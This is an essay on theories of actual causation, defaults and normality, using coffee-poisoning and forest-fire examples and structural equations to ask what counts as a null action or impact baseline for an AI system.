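# Defaults and normality in theories of actual causation, and what counts as doing nothing for an AI system

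## Causal models, actual causes and the idea of a null action

Actual causation is the relation between one particular event and another that it caused, such as a drought and the famine that followed from it, or an overdose of morphine and a patient's death. Philosophers also call it token causation, to distinguish it from what general claims such as "drowsy driving causes crashes" describe. Many theories of actual causation compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Some AI safety researchers similarly judge an AI system by what it changed, relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing. But a system may be able to wait, refuse, hand the task back, shut itself down or carry on as before, and each of these could arguably count as doing nothing.

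Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the idea of a null action without settling what counts as doing nothing. It contains a short list of hard constraints, things Claude must never do whatever its instructions. Because the constraints only forbid actions, Claude can always satisfy all of them at once by what the document calls "the null action of refusal". This can mean either staying passive or explaining that the request would violate Claude's principles. Neither behavior breaks a constraint, but the difference would matter to anyone who wanted to measure what Claude changed by comparison with the null action. A user who receives an explanation may rephrase the request or take it elsewhere, while a user who receives silence may suspect a fault. Anthropic also warns that overcautious refusal has serious downsides,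 even though it satisfies the constraints.

Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards, has a more technical version of the idea. Designers compare an agent's effects with a state or course of events called an impact baseline. The agent usually loses more reward the further its effects depart from the baseline, and the amount lost is the impact penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build their baseline from a no-op, an action that the designer labels as having no effect. They assume that taking it amounts to turning the agent off for that step. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had earlier used a baseline in which the AI is never switched on. They imagine a signal that travels along a wire to switch the AI on, and they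 compare the world in which the signal arrives with the world in which something blocks it.

An idle agent and an absent one can lead to very different outcomes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, treat the value attained with no agent deployed as the threshold between beneficial and detrimental performance, and they model the agent's absence separately from all of its actions. In their toy example, the state of the world is a square on a 48-by-48 grid, and people want it to be near one particular square and to avoid another. With no agent, human activity moves the state a step closer to the good square four times out of five. A deployed agent moves the state in their place, and one of its five actions is to stay. They calculate that the world without the agent has a value of about 7.8, of which roughly 4.1 comes from the favorable starting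 position and 3.7 from the improvements that people go on to make. An agent that chose "stay" forever would attain only the 4.1, and so would count as detrimental. This may be an artifact of a very simple model, in which the agent's presence halts everyone else's work, but an assistant that people are counting on could also leave them worse off by doing nothing than by being absent.

### The poisoned coffee

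We need a causal model to say what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that state how each depends on the others. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, introduces the method with an example in which Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Victim drinks it and dies. If Assassin had not poisoned the coffee, a second killer, Backup, would have done so, and Victim would still have died. Victim would have lived if no one had poisoned the coffee.

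Let A be 1 if Assassin poisons the coffee and 0 if not. Let B be 1 if Backup poisons it and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if Victim dies and 0 if not. The equations are:

- A = 1
- B = not A
- D = A or B

The first equation only records what Assassin did. The second contains two conditional claims: if Assassin poisons the coffee, Backup does not, and if Assassin does not, Backup does. The third contains four, one for each combination of values of A and B, and Victim survives in only one of them. In each equation, the right-hand side determines the variable on the left, but not the reverse. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, compare the equals sign to assignment in a programming language.

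An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing that variable's equation with the value and leaving every other equation alone. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who gave the framework its modern form, describes this as surgical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Replacing the equation prevents us from reasoning backwards from an effect to its causes. For example, to ask what would have happened had Victim survived, we set D to 0. This replaces only the third equation, so A remains 1. We therefore conclude that Assassin still poisoned the coffee and Victim somehow lived, not that nobody poisoned it.

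A variable Y counterfactually depends on a variable X if setting X to some value other than its actual one would change the value of Y. The simplest theory of actual causation equates causation with counterfactual dependence, so Assassin's act caused the death if and only if the death depends on it. If A is set to 0, the second equation gives B = 1, because Backup steps in, and the third gives D = 1. Victim dies either way, so D does not depend on A, and the simple theory implies that Assassin's act did not cause the death.

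| Situation | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0, with B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost everyone thinks this verdict is wrong. Philosophers call such cases preemption, because one event causes the outcome before a backup can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes the judgment that the preempting event is a cause as nearly universal, though Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens dissent. The same problem can arise without a backup. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Because either would have been enough to burn the forest, the "but for" test that courts use in injury cases, applied naively, implies that neither caused the fire.

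The last row of the table shows a common repair, which holds B at its actual value of 0 before setting A to 0. If Assassin had not poisoned the coffee and Backup still had not, Victim would have lived, so D again depends on A. Hitchcock had earlier proposed a theory along these lines, and Joseph Halpern and Pearl had proposed another. The repair has counterexamples of its own. It also relies on a situation that the equations by themselves would never produce, since Backup was determined to act if Assassin did not. The verdict about what caused the death therefore depends on which unrealized situation one compares with the real one.

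Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the choice of variables in a causal model is partly subjective, but that once someone has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct. In principle, one can check the equations by intervening. Hitchcock also distinguishes the pattern of dependence that the equations represent from actual causation. The pattern is enough to predict whether Victim will survive and to work out how to save him. People use judgments of actual causation afterwards, when they ask whose act was responsible. A designer who wants to know what an AI system changed could use the equations without making such a judgment, but she would also need to know which value to give the variable for the system's behavior when she computes the alternative.

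### The antidote withheld

With Assassin this did not come up, because "does not poison the coffee" seemed an obvious alternative to poisoning it. Inaction becomes a puzzle when it is itself a candidate cause. In another of Hitchcock's cases Assassin again poisons the coffee, but there is no Backup. Instead there is Bodyguard, who has an antidote that would neutralize the poison and refrains from giving it. Victim dies. Let A and D mean what they meant before, and let B now be 1 if Bodyguard gives the antidote and 0 if she does not:

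- A = 1
- B = 0
- D = A and not B

Victim lives if A is set to 0, and also if B is set to 1. The death therefore depends on Bodyguard's inaction just as it depends on the poisoning, and no repair is needed to show this. Yet the two seem different. "Assassin poisoned the coffee and Victim died" is a complete story, whereas "Bodyguard kept the antidote in her pocket and Victim died" leaves a listener asking what Victim was dying of. Hitchcock traces this apparent difference to default values, the values that variables take when nothing intervenes. He leaves open whether an omission, such as Bodyguard's not giving the antidote, is a genuine cause.

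Others do take sides, such as the philosopher David Armstrong, who held that only positive factors drive events in nature and omissions do not. On that view Bodyguard caused nothing, which seems hard to accept when Bodyguard's job was to keep Victim alive. Counting every omission on which an outcome depends as a cause also has an awkward result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactual theories, a gardener fails to water someone's flowers and they die. They would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, so their death depends on her omission as much as on the gardener's. Yet many people will blame the gardener and deny that the Queen had anything to do with it.

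The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré take a different approach, which bears more directly on AI systems. They suggest that a negative statement describes what did happen by contrasting it with what might have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the metaphysics of causation gives the example of Anna, who took a stroll when she might have watered her plant. "Anna's failure to water the plant" can be a way of referring to the stroll. Bodyguard was also doing something while she withheld the antidote. She may have been reading a newspaper or walking out of the door. The value B = 0 covers all of these actions, which is acceptable in this model because they make no difference to whether Victim dies. If one of them had been telephoning for an ambulance, grouping them together might have hidden a difference that mattered.

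The problem is worse for an AI agent. An agent that works on a computer may have thousands of commands available at each step. Not deleting a file could mean copying it, encrypting it, asking the user about it or producing no output, and these leave the world in different states. To compute what the agent changed by deleting the file, someone has to choose one of these alternatives and put it into the equations.

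### What a privileged null action would need

A designer can always stipulate a null action, and for many purposes that may be good enough. A privileged null action, one determined by facts about the situation, would be better. The four conditions below are a working test for any criterion meant to identify one. They are this report's own and do not come from the works discussed above.

1. The criterion selects some option that the system has.
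2. It selects only one.
3. It does so without relying on the designer's norms, meaning the purposes, standards and expectations of those who build or deploy the system.
4. The option that it selects is worth comparing with.

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on, which a system that is already running cannot choose. This is not a problem for their approach, because they compare whole worlds and do not need the AI to be able to bring about the comparison world. (They do need some chance that the AI stays off, because they condition on that event.) But the baseline does not determine which of a running system's options is the inactive one. Identifying that option takes a further assumption, such as the one Krakovna and colleagues make when they equate the no-op with being off for a step.

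Criteria for a null action more often fail by selecting too many options. Anthropic's null action, for example, covers both silence and explanation. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals for keeping an AI's effects small, describes a baseline on which the agent has never acted. This can mean that the agent was never turned on, or that it produces some output that "we would consider" to be doing nothing, such as an empty string. A criterion doesn't need to separate options that don't differ in any way relevant to the comparison. An empty string and a short refusal have no relevant difference if the only question is whether a constraint was broken, but they clearly do if the question is what the user does next.

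The null action should be defined without appeal to the designer's norms. In a simulated environment the designer wrote the rules, so she can name an action "no-op" and make sure that it has no effect. Outside such environments the label doesn't guarantee this, and a theory of defaults might pick out the null action by relying on the designer's wishes again. Halpern and Hitchcock note that defaults can represent moral obligations and social conventions as well as statistical information. If the null action is whatever the designer expects of the system, a low measured impact shows mainly that the system met her expectations, however careless they were.

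Even a unique option that can be found without the designer's help may be a poor baseline. Naiff and Goel describe a self-driving car about to enter a curve. If the car does nothing, it crashes, so a measure that uses the crash as its baseline will record steering through the curve as a large effect. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes the general point that inaction baselines do not always represent safe policies. Bodyguard's case shows the opposite danger, since Victim is dead even though she changed nothing compared with standing by.

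This last condition is the loosest of the four, because whether an option is worth comparing with depends on the purpose of the comparison. A regulator looking for damage and an engineer looking for side effects might reasonably want different reference points. This is consistent with the third condition, which excludes the designer's norms, because the two conditions apply at different stages. The criterion must select an option without relying on those norms. Someone who then assesses the selection may appeal to any values, including the designer's, as long as she does not adjust the criterion until it yields the option she wanted.

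## Why causal structure alone does not mark one option as inaction

The equations of a causal model do not show which value of an action variable is the inactive one. Two situations can have the same equations and the same actual values even though people judge their causes differently and an act in one corresponds to an inaction in the other. Philosophers call this the problem of isomorphism. Two models are isomorphic when they differ only in the names and meanings of their variables. A designer who wants a null action that does not depend on the designer's own norms therefore cannot identify it from the equations alone, even though anyone can in principle check the equations by intervening.

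### The forest fire and the needless antidote

Take the forest fire again. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, M be 1 if the arsonist drops a lit match, and F be 1 if the forest burns:

- L = 1
- M = 1
- F = L or M

The fire depends on neither the lightning nor the match individually, yet it seems reasonable to call both causes. Halpern and Pearl's definition gives this result by testing the lightning in a situation without the match (M = 0). There the forest burns if lightning strikes and survives if it does not. In the Assassin and Backup case, holding Backup at his actual value was enough, but here M has to take a value it did not actually have, which the definition allows under certain restrictions.

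Halpern and Hitchcock's *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) compares the fire with a case that philosophers call bogus prevention. Assassin has a lethal poison but loses his nerve and does not put it in Victim's coffee. Bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralized the poison, and Victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause Victim's survival, because there was no poison in the coffee to neutralize.

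The equation for Victim's death is the one from the case of the withheld antidote, D = A and not B. Only the actual values have changed: A is now 0 and B is 1. But nothing obliges us to use 1 for poisoning and for death. Let R be 1 if Assassin refrains from poisoning the coffee and 0 if he poisons it, and let S be 1 if Victim survives. Victim dies only if there is poison and no antidote, so he survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. The equations become:

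- R = 1
- B = 1
- S = R or B

| Forest fire | Bogus prevention |
|---|---|
| L = 1: lightning strikes | R = 1: Assassin refrains from poisoning |
| M = 1: the arsonist drops a match | B = 1: Bodyguard gives the antidote |
| F = L or M: the forest burns | S = R or B: Victim survives |

The two models have the same equations and actual values, with the antidote in place of the match. To test the antidote as we tested the lightning, we suppose that Assassin did poison the coffee (R = 0). Victim's survival then depends on the antidote, so the definition that makes the match a cause of the fire also makes the antidote a cause of the survival. A stricter definition, which held every other variable at its actual value, would not count the antidote as a cause, but it would not count the match or the lightning as one either. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat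 the match and the antidote alike.

Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, makes a similar argument with neuron diagrams, which show cells that either fire or stay at rest, joined by lines through which they stimulate or inhibit one another. One diagram shows preemption, in which a cell makes another fire while shutting off a backup that would otherwise have done so. The other shows what Hall calls a short circuit, in which a cell sets off a threat to some outcome and also blocks that threat. The usual labels, 1 for firing and 0 for rest, are arbitrary, and if 1 stands for rest in one of the cells, the two diagrams have the same equations.

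*Graded Causation and Defaults* takes from Hitchcock a story about two corrupt bodyguards that has the same structure as the short circuit. The bodyguards want to look as though they have foiled a poisoning. One puts an antidote in the drink, and the other adds poison only after seeing that the antidote is in. Let B be 1 if the first bodyguard gives the antidote, and let R be 1 if the second refrains from adding poison. Then R = not B, and Victim survives if B or R is 1. These equations have the same form as those of the original poisoned coffee, in which Backup acts only if Assassin does not. Nearly everyone says that Assassin's act caused the death in the coffee case, but most people deny that the antidote saved Victim, since without it there would have been no danger.

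Each pair is imperfect evidence about causation. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, concedes that intuitions about two simultaneous sufficient causes are less vivid than those about bogus prevention, and some philosophers are willing to say that the corrupt bodyguard's antidote did cause the survival. But the consequences for inaction depend only on the fact that L = 1 stands for a lightning strike and R = 1 for an assassin keeping his poison in his pocket, not on these intuitions.

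### A structural test for inaction, and why it fails

Defining an inactive option as one that leaves the outcome to the other variables does not reliably identify inaction from the equations. The definition works in the forest fire example, where a lightning strike burns the forest whatever the arsonist does, but without lightning the outcome depends on him. In bogus prevention, however, it classifies poisoning the coffee as inaction, because Victim's survival depends on Bodyguard only if Assassin poisons the coffee. If Assassin refrains, Victim is safe whatever Bodyguard does.

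Suppose an agent keeps a firewall running on a company's network. The test would count the agent as inactive only when it switched the firewall off. While the firewall runs, the data are safe even if the staff are careless. If the agent switches it off, the data are safe only if the staff take their own precautions, so the equation again has the form S = R or B. The test might still appeal to a designer, because an inactive AI system sounds like one that leaves matters to people.

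Other tests that use only the equations will have the same problem. Such a test must select the same value for L and R. If it selects 0, then poisoning counts as inaction, and if it selects 1, then a lightning strike counts as the inactive state of the weather. Letting the test use the variables' actual values doesn't help, since both are 1. If the test selects neither value, or both, it hasn't identified a null action.

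So the difference between poisoning and refraining must come from somewhere other than the equations. Many theorists respond by adding defaults to the causal model. Hall distinguishes a system's default states from deviations, and Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible situations by normality. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Causation, Production, and Dependence* makes a list of default and deviant values the fifth component of a causal model, alongside the variables, their values and the equations. If causation required such a list, we would have some reason to expect a default value for an AI system's action too, but critics of defaults deny that causation requires one.

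### A missing variable

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue that when two models match but our judgments differ, we should suspect that one of the models is a poor representation of its situation. The model of bogus prevention leaves out whether the antidote neutralized any poison. McDonald writes out the improved version. Let U be 1 if the antidote neutralizes poison in the coffee and 0 if it does not:

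- R = 1
- B = 1
- U = B and not R
- S = R or U

There was no poison to neutralize, so U is actually 0. The antidote can now affect Victim's survival only through U. Blanchard and Schaffer adopt a definition of causation from earlier work by Hitchcock, under which we may set R to either value as long as U and S keep their actual values. With R at 1, Victim survives whether or not Bodyguard gives the antidote. With R at 0, the coffee contains poison and the antidote neutralizes it, which changes U from 0 to 1, so the definition rules out this setting. The antidote is therefore not a cause. The forest fire story does not call for a similar variable, so the match and the lightning remain causes. We reach both results without appealing to defaults.

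Blanchard and Schaffer require a model to include the essential structure of its situation. McDonald objects that this does not explain which structure is essential, and so may rely on the causal intuitions that a theory is supposed to explain. She proposes a more exact rule, Evident Mediation. If Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, her throw affects the window only through the rock's hitting it. A variable for the hit would replace the throw in the equation for the window, so a model can safely leave it out. But when we add the neutralization variable U, R stays beside it in the equation for S, which means that Assassin's choice affects Victim by two routes that a model without U merges. McDonald's rule requires a model to include any event that would mediate in this partial way, provided that the model would still be accurate.

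The rule also handles two cases that Hall thought a theory needs defaults to tell apart. A neighborhood patrol that stops a burglary causes a family to sleep peacefully. On a night when nobody attempts a burglary, the patrol is only a safeguard. McDonald tells the cases apart by adding a variable for whether the patrol prevents anything.

Short circuits are harder to handle, because even with a neutralization variable, the corrupt bodyguard's antidote still counts as a cause of Victim's survival. Blanchard and Schaffer suggest that the remaining fault may lie in the definition of causation, while McDonald is inclined to accept that the antidote is a cause. She grants that theories with defaults keep an advantage for anyone who finds that verdict unacceptable. She also grants that we would check for missing variables partly by seeing whether the model reproduces our intuitions, which would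 make it hard to use the model to correct them. Still, the reply to bogus prevention seems to me about as good as a defender of norm-free causation could hope for.

The improved model still does not identify inaction. McDonald uses the same four equations for a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the empty frame. Suzy's throw takes the place of R, Assassin's refraining from poisoning. Billy's throw takes the place of B, and the arrival of his rock at the glass takes the place of U. This match is not a problem for a theory of causation, because Billy's throw did not break the window and the antidote did not save Victim. But a rule that used these equations to pick out refraining as Assassin's null action would also pick out throwing a rock as Suzy's.

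### Unclear norms and biased judges

The critics also object to defaults directly. Blanchard and Schaffer, quoted in Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, complain that defaults "come close to a free parameter" in an otherwise precise theory, so a theorist can choose them to get the verdict she wants. McDonald adds that a complete theory must explain which norms matter and how to weigh them when they conflict. She also worries that defaults may conflict with realism about causation, because if rules about who may borrow pens from a department office help determine what caused what, then causation is partly a product of our conventions.

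Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, agrees that normality orderings are unclear. He also argues that they face counterexamples and predict conflicting intuitions in cases where our judgments are firm. He is more pessimistic than Blanchard and Schaffer, because he thinks isomorphism shows that theories built from structural equations cannot be complete accounts of actual causation, with or without a normality ordering, although the models remain useful for representing causal structure. This may matter little to a designer, who can use the equations without a definition of actual causation.

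Experiments find that people are more likely to call an action a cause when it breaks a moral rule or a policy, which supports the use of defaults in theories of causation. Blanchard and Schaffer attribute this finding to bias. They argue that people have a norm-free concept of causation, but that disapproval interferes with how people apply it. If that is right, a designer who based her null action on ordinary causal judgments would build the bias into her measurements. Removing the bias would still not give her a null action, because even an unbiased judge would need some alternative to compare with in order to tell what an agent changed.

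### Which alternatives to take seriously

Blanchard and Schaffer's treatment of the gardener and the Queen illustrates this difficulty. They hold that a model should include only possibilities we are willing to take seriously. We can easily imagine the gardener watering the flowers, but the idea of the Queen arriving with a watering can is too ridiculous to take seriously. The model should therefore have no variable for the Queen, and without one her omission cannot be a cause in the model.

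Fischer sees a tension between this proposal and the complaint about unclear, biased norms. Someone might hold the eccentric view that watering the flowers is the Queen's job and that the gardener ought to leave them alone. Following the same advice, this person would include the Queen in the model and leave out the gardener. What we take seriously presumably depends on much the same ideas of normality as defaults do, and now those ideas affect the whole model. Fischer concludes that if something unclear has to enter, defaults are a better place for it than the choice of variables.

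The objection is fairly strong for AI agents, which usually have many more options than a gardener. Suppose a designer models an agent's treatment of an old file with two values, "delete" and "archive", because she considers nothing else a serious possibility. In this model, not deleting the file means archiving it. She therefore measures the effects of deletion against those of archiving, although she never described archiving as a null action.

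McDonald generalizes the point in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, where she argues that a causal model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities, which she calls a modal profile. One of her examples is a pigeon named Alice, who pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. If we hold fixed what the factory makes, Alice would peck if a chip were red, because the only red chips are scarlet. If chips could be any color, she might not, because a red chip could be some other shade. The meaning of "not red" changes too, from cyan in the factory yard to any color except red elsewhere.

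Omissions depend on the space of possibilities in the same way. In another of her examples, the Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant dies. The greenhouse is unlocked only from 12:00 to 12:20, and biscuits are out only during that time, in a tearoom twenty minutes' run away. The Prince must therefore either eat biscuits or water the plant, and his eating biscuits counts as a cause of the plant's death. If he could have done both, eating the biscuits is irrelevant to the plant's death. McDonald accepts both verdicts, each relative to its own possibilities. She says that we choose which space of possibilities to attend to, but once we have chosen, what causes what is not up to us.

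Consider a system that can either approve a loan application or refer it to a human officer. Each option is the only alternative to the other, so the interface does not determine which one is inaction. The designer built the interface, but its having two outputs is a fact about the system and does not depend on her norms or on what she wants. The causal facts also give us no reason that we must hold the interface fixed, since the system could crash or leave the application unanswered until it expired.

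### Replacing the null action with a contrast

Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* offers an account without a privileged alternative. He argues that causal claims are sensitive to contrasts, and that these contrasts can replace the defaults or models that others use. A claim such as "the switch caused the train to arrive" is incomplete until context supplies the alternatives to what happened. In his example, someone sets a railway switch to local, and the train carries its passengers slowly to the station. The express setting would have sent the train there quickly, and the broken setting would have sent it to disaster.

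Setting the switch to local rather than broken caused the passengers to arrive. They would also have arrived if it had been set to express, so setting it to local rather than express did not cause their arrival, but it did cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly. All of these statements can be true of a single movement of the switch, and we can assess them without deciding which setting counts as leaving the switch alone.

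This would suit many questions about AI systems. An engineer could report what changed because an agent deleted a file rather than archiving it, and separately what changed because it deleted the file rather than asking the user. Both reports would be correct, and neither would describe archiving or asking as inaction. But somebody has to supply the contrasts. Schaffer says that a causal claim needs at least two, one for the cause and one for the effect, and that there is no obvious general procedure for recovering them from a conversation. An impact penalty is also a single number at each step, so its designer must choose one contrast or a rule for combining several.

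None of the critics' proposals removes the need to choose a null action. If the critics are right, causation itself does not require a default value for every variable, which undermines one reason to expect a privileged null action. But the designer's judgment can still enter through the variables she includes, the possibilities she allows or the contrast she names. Some of these are better places for it than others because they make the judgment much easier to notice.

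Halpern and Hitchcock argued that people can agree on a causal model and still disagree about causes because they differ about what is normal. For example, suppose a homeowner goes on vacation in hot weather, her neighbor doesn't water her flowers, and they die. Some philosophers count the neighbor's omission as a cause, and others count only the weather. Fischer distinguishes two readings of this argument. The descriptive reading is about how people who disagree actually reason. Fischer thinks the argument is weak on this reading because those people may well have different models in mind. He also doubts that those who deny that omissions are causes regard absences as more normal than positive events, since living people, for example, breathe more often than not.

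On the prescriptive reading, the argument concerns how people who disagree ought to represent their dispute, and here Fischer defends defaults. His example is a dispute about rescue ships in the central Mediterranean. Frontex, the European border agency, claimed that rescue missions near Libya had encouraged more dangerous crossings and so contributed to a rise in deaths between 2015 and 2016. The research group Forensic Oceanography disputed this and pointed to other factors, such as the involvement of Libyan militias. The two also started from different views of what was normal. Frontex's account suggested that the private rescue missions were new, while Forensic Oceanography described them as replacing state missions that European governments had withdrawn at the end of 2014.

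Fischer recommends that both sides include every disputed variable and express their normative disagreement through the defaults. If one side leaves a variable out, nobody can tell whether it believes the factor makes no difference or refuses to consider changing it. With a shared model, the two sides can argue separately about whether rescue missions lead to riskier crossings and whether the presence or absence of rescue ships is the proper state to compare with.

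The same practice would improve the designer's model of the old file. Suppose she lists deleting, archiving, asking the user and producing no output, and states that she will compare deletion with producing no output. A colleague can then object that asking would be a better comparison. If her model contains only deleting and archiving, the colleague may not realize that she chose what to compare deletion with.

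## Defaults as what a system does when left alone

A designer who states the comparison openly lets colleagues dispute it, but still has to choose it. Several theorists would, in many cases, determine the default from how the system itself behaves. They take a variable's default value to be the one it has when nothing interferes, so a switch stays where it is and a resting nerve cell stays at rest, regardless of what anyone wants. This idea of a default depends less on norms than its rivals do, so it is the natural place to look for a null action that does not depend on the designer.

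### States that sustain themselves

Hitchcock defines the default value of a variable as the one we would expect if we knew nothing about intervening causes. This expectation relies on some states being self-sustaining, which means that a system in such a state stays there without help from any other cause. We need a theory to tell us which states these are, and Hitchcock allows everyday theories as well as scientific ones because he wants to explain everyday causal judgments. In Newtonian physics, velocity is self-sustaining but acceleration is not, so a ball drifting through empty space keeps its velocity but speeds up only while a force acts on it.

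A variable's default value can change over time. If Aristotle had been right that objects come to rest unless something pushes them, the default velocity would always be zero. For Newton no velocity is special, and an object's default velocity at a later time is whatever velocity it had earlier. Hitchcock calls such a variable inertial and writes Def(V₂) = V₁, where V₁ is the earlier velocity and V₂ the later one. He thinks being alive or dead works similarly. In most stories we expect a person to stay alive, but in the story of Lazarus we expect the dead man to stay dead until Jesus intervenes.

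This matters in a case that has troubled counterfactual theories. Assassin and a second poisoner, Badgirl, both poison Victim's coffee, which he drinks at noon. Assassin's poison kills within an hour, while Badgirl's takes between one and two hours. Victim is dead at 1:00 and still dead at 2:00. Either poison alone would have left him dead by 2:00, yet only Assassin killed him. If "alive" were the default at both times, Hitchcock's theory could not rule out Badgirl as a cause of his being dead at 2:00. If the default at 2:00 is instead whatever state Victim was in at 1:00, his being dead at 2:00 is a mere continuation, and Badgirl's poison isn't needed to explain it. The default then depends on history, because changing a self-sustaining state also changes what the system will do when left alone afterwards.

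For human actions, Hitchcock adds the rule of thumb that we tend to treat states that require voluntary bodily motion as deviant, and states compatible with keeping still as defaults. This fits the coffee cases, where poisoning the cup and giving the antidote both take movement. But the rule can conflict with the definition. Someone strolling along a path will probably keep walking unless something stops her, so her walking looks self-sustaining even though it takes voluntary motion throughout. The rule can also allow more than one default. Bodyguard may be sitting motionless because she is asleep, because she is listening at the door, or because she has decided to keep quiet about the poison.

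A default can also be an activity rather than an absence. Poison kills Victim only because his digestion carries it into his blood. Digestion continues by itself unless something disturbs it, so Hitchcock treats its normal working as the default and its failure as deviant. For a system that is already running, the default may be to keep running.

### Self-contained networks

To explain why the withheld antidote seems different from the poison, Hitchcock starts from a rule he calls the Principle of Sufficient Reason, after Leibniz's principle that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. In Hitchcock's version, only deviant values need a reason. If all the variables that directly determine a variable take their default values, that variable takes its default value too.

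A model can violate the principle, and Hitchcock takes a violation as a sign that the model leaves out some influence. To check a particular causal claim, he considers the network made up of the candidate cause, the effect and every variable on a path between them. The network is self-contained if each variable after the candidate cause would take its default value when the variables that determine it within the network take theirs and all variables outside the network keep their actual values. Hitchcock's central proposal is that we are strongly inclined to equate causation with counterfactual dependence when the network is self-contained.

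In the case of the withheld antidote, D = A and not B, where A is the poison, B is the antidote and D is the death. All three variables default to 0, and in this case A is 1 and B is 0. The network from the poisoning to the death contains only A and D. It is self-contained because returning A to 0 while B stays at 0 also returns D to 0. The death also depends on the poisoning, so the poisoning is a cause. The network from Bodyguard's inaction to the death contains only B and D. B is already at its default, but D takes the deviant value 1 because A stays at 1. This network is not self-contained, since explaining the death requires mentioning the poison, which is outside it.

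Hitchcock calls this second relation parasitic dependence. The death does depend on Bodyguard's inaction, but only because of a process that Assassin started. The same test gives the following results for the other coffee stories:

| Candidate cause | Is the network self-contained? | Does the outcome depend on it? | What Hitchcock expects people to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassin's poisoning, with the antidote withheld | Yes | Yes | A cause |
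| Bodyguard's withholding the antidote | No | Yes | Opinions divide |
| The needless antidote | Yes | No | Not a cause |
| The corrupt bodyguard's antidote | Yes | No | Not a cause |
| Assassin's poisoning, with Backup waiting | No | No | The test gives no answer |

In the last case Hitchcock falls back on the older repair and holds the variable for Backup at its actual value. The test also gives no verdict on the forest fire, which has the same equations as the needless antidote, because lightning burns the forest even when the match is at its default. This leaves Hitchcock free to distinguish the two cases by counting the match as a cause and excluding the antidote.

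The test does less well when two bodyguards each put a sufficient dose of antidote into coffee that really is poisoned. Each network is self-contained, and Victim's survival depends on neither dose, so by this test neither bodyguard saved him. Hitchcock concedes that this may seem counterintuitive, but replies that the first dose neutralized the poison, and that a model with variables for the state of the coffee after each dose gives that result.

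More importantly here, the principle only checks whether a set of defaults is coherent, so we need another source for the defaults themselves. In the forest fire example, taking no lightning, no dropped match and no fire as the defaults satisfies the principle. So does the absurd assignment on which lightning, a dropped match and a fire are all defaults, because the forest burns when the other two occur.

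### Returning a situation to rest

Hall proposes a more direct test, which is to ask what a system would do if nothing acted on it. He admits that "acting" is a causal word. That is awkward for a theory meant to explain causation, but arguably less so for someone who only wants to find a null action and is willing to take causal facts for granted. Even so, she could not apply the test from the equations alone. The equation for a nerve cell gives the cell's behavior under each combination of incoming signals. To work out the cell's default, she would have to know which combination counts as no signal, and that depends on the defaults of the neighboring cells.

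Hall uses the defaults to define what he calls reductions of a situation, which are versions of it in which every variable has either its actual value or its default value. To make one, we return some of the deviant starting conditions to their defaults and let the equations determine the rest. One event causes another if the second depends on the first, either in the actual situation or in some reduction in which both events still occur.

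His preemption diagram has five cells, for which 1 means firing and 0, the default, means rest. Cells C and A both fire at the start. C stimulates D, A would stimulate B, and either D or B would make E fire. But C also inhibits B:

- C = 1
- A = 1
- D = C
- B = A and not C
- E = D or B

| Situation | C | A | D | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A returned to rest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
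| A and C both at rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the actual situation, E does not depend on C, because without C the backup cell B would have fired. The second row is a reduction, since A has its default value and everything else is unchanged. In this reduction, E fires if and only if C fires, so C is a cause of E's firing.

To credit A in the same way, we would have to return C to rest and leave A firing. But then B would fire. Since B didn't actually fire and doesn't fire by default, the result is not a reduction. A therefore gets no credit, which seems right for a backup that C shut off.

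Reductions can only return deviant variables to their defaults, which is why Hall can treat the match and the needless antidote differently. Taking away the match is a reduction, so we can use it to test whether the lightning was a cause. To make Victim's survival depend on the antidote, we would have to add poison, which is not a reduction because the actual coffee had no poison and the default is also no poison.

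### Two ways to trace a process

*How to Trace a Causal Process* (Gallow 2022) gives defaults a different role. We often identify causes by following a chain of consequences. Cold weather stiffened the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*, gas leaked past them and burned a hole in the fuel tank, and the shuttle exploded, so the cold was a cause of the disaster. But a similar chain leads from the Soviet missiles in Cuba to American invasion plans, to secret negotiations and finally to peace, and few people would say the missiles caused the peace.

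Gallow's remedy is to restrict how we trace an event's consequences. We can follow all and only the deviant ones, leaving out any variable that ends up at a more default value than it would otherwise have had, or we can follow every consequence, including the default ones. We can switch from the first method to the second partway, but we must then include every consequence until the branches rejoin in a single deviant one. With either method, when several included consequences bear on the same variable, we must reverse them all together to see whether that variable changes.

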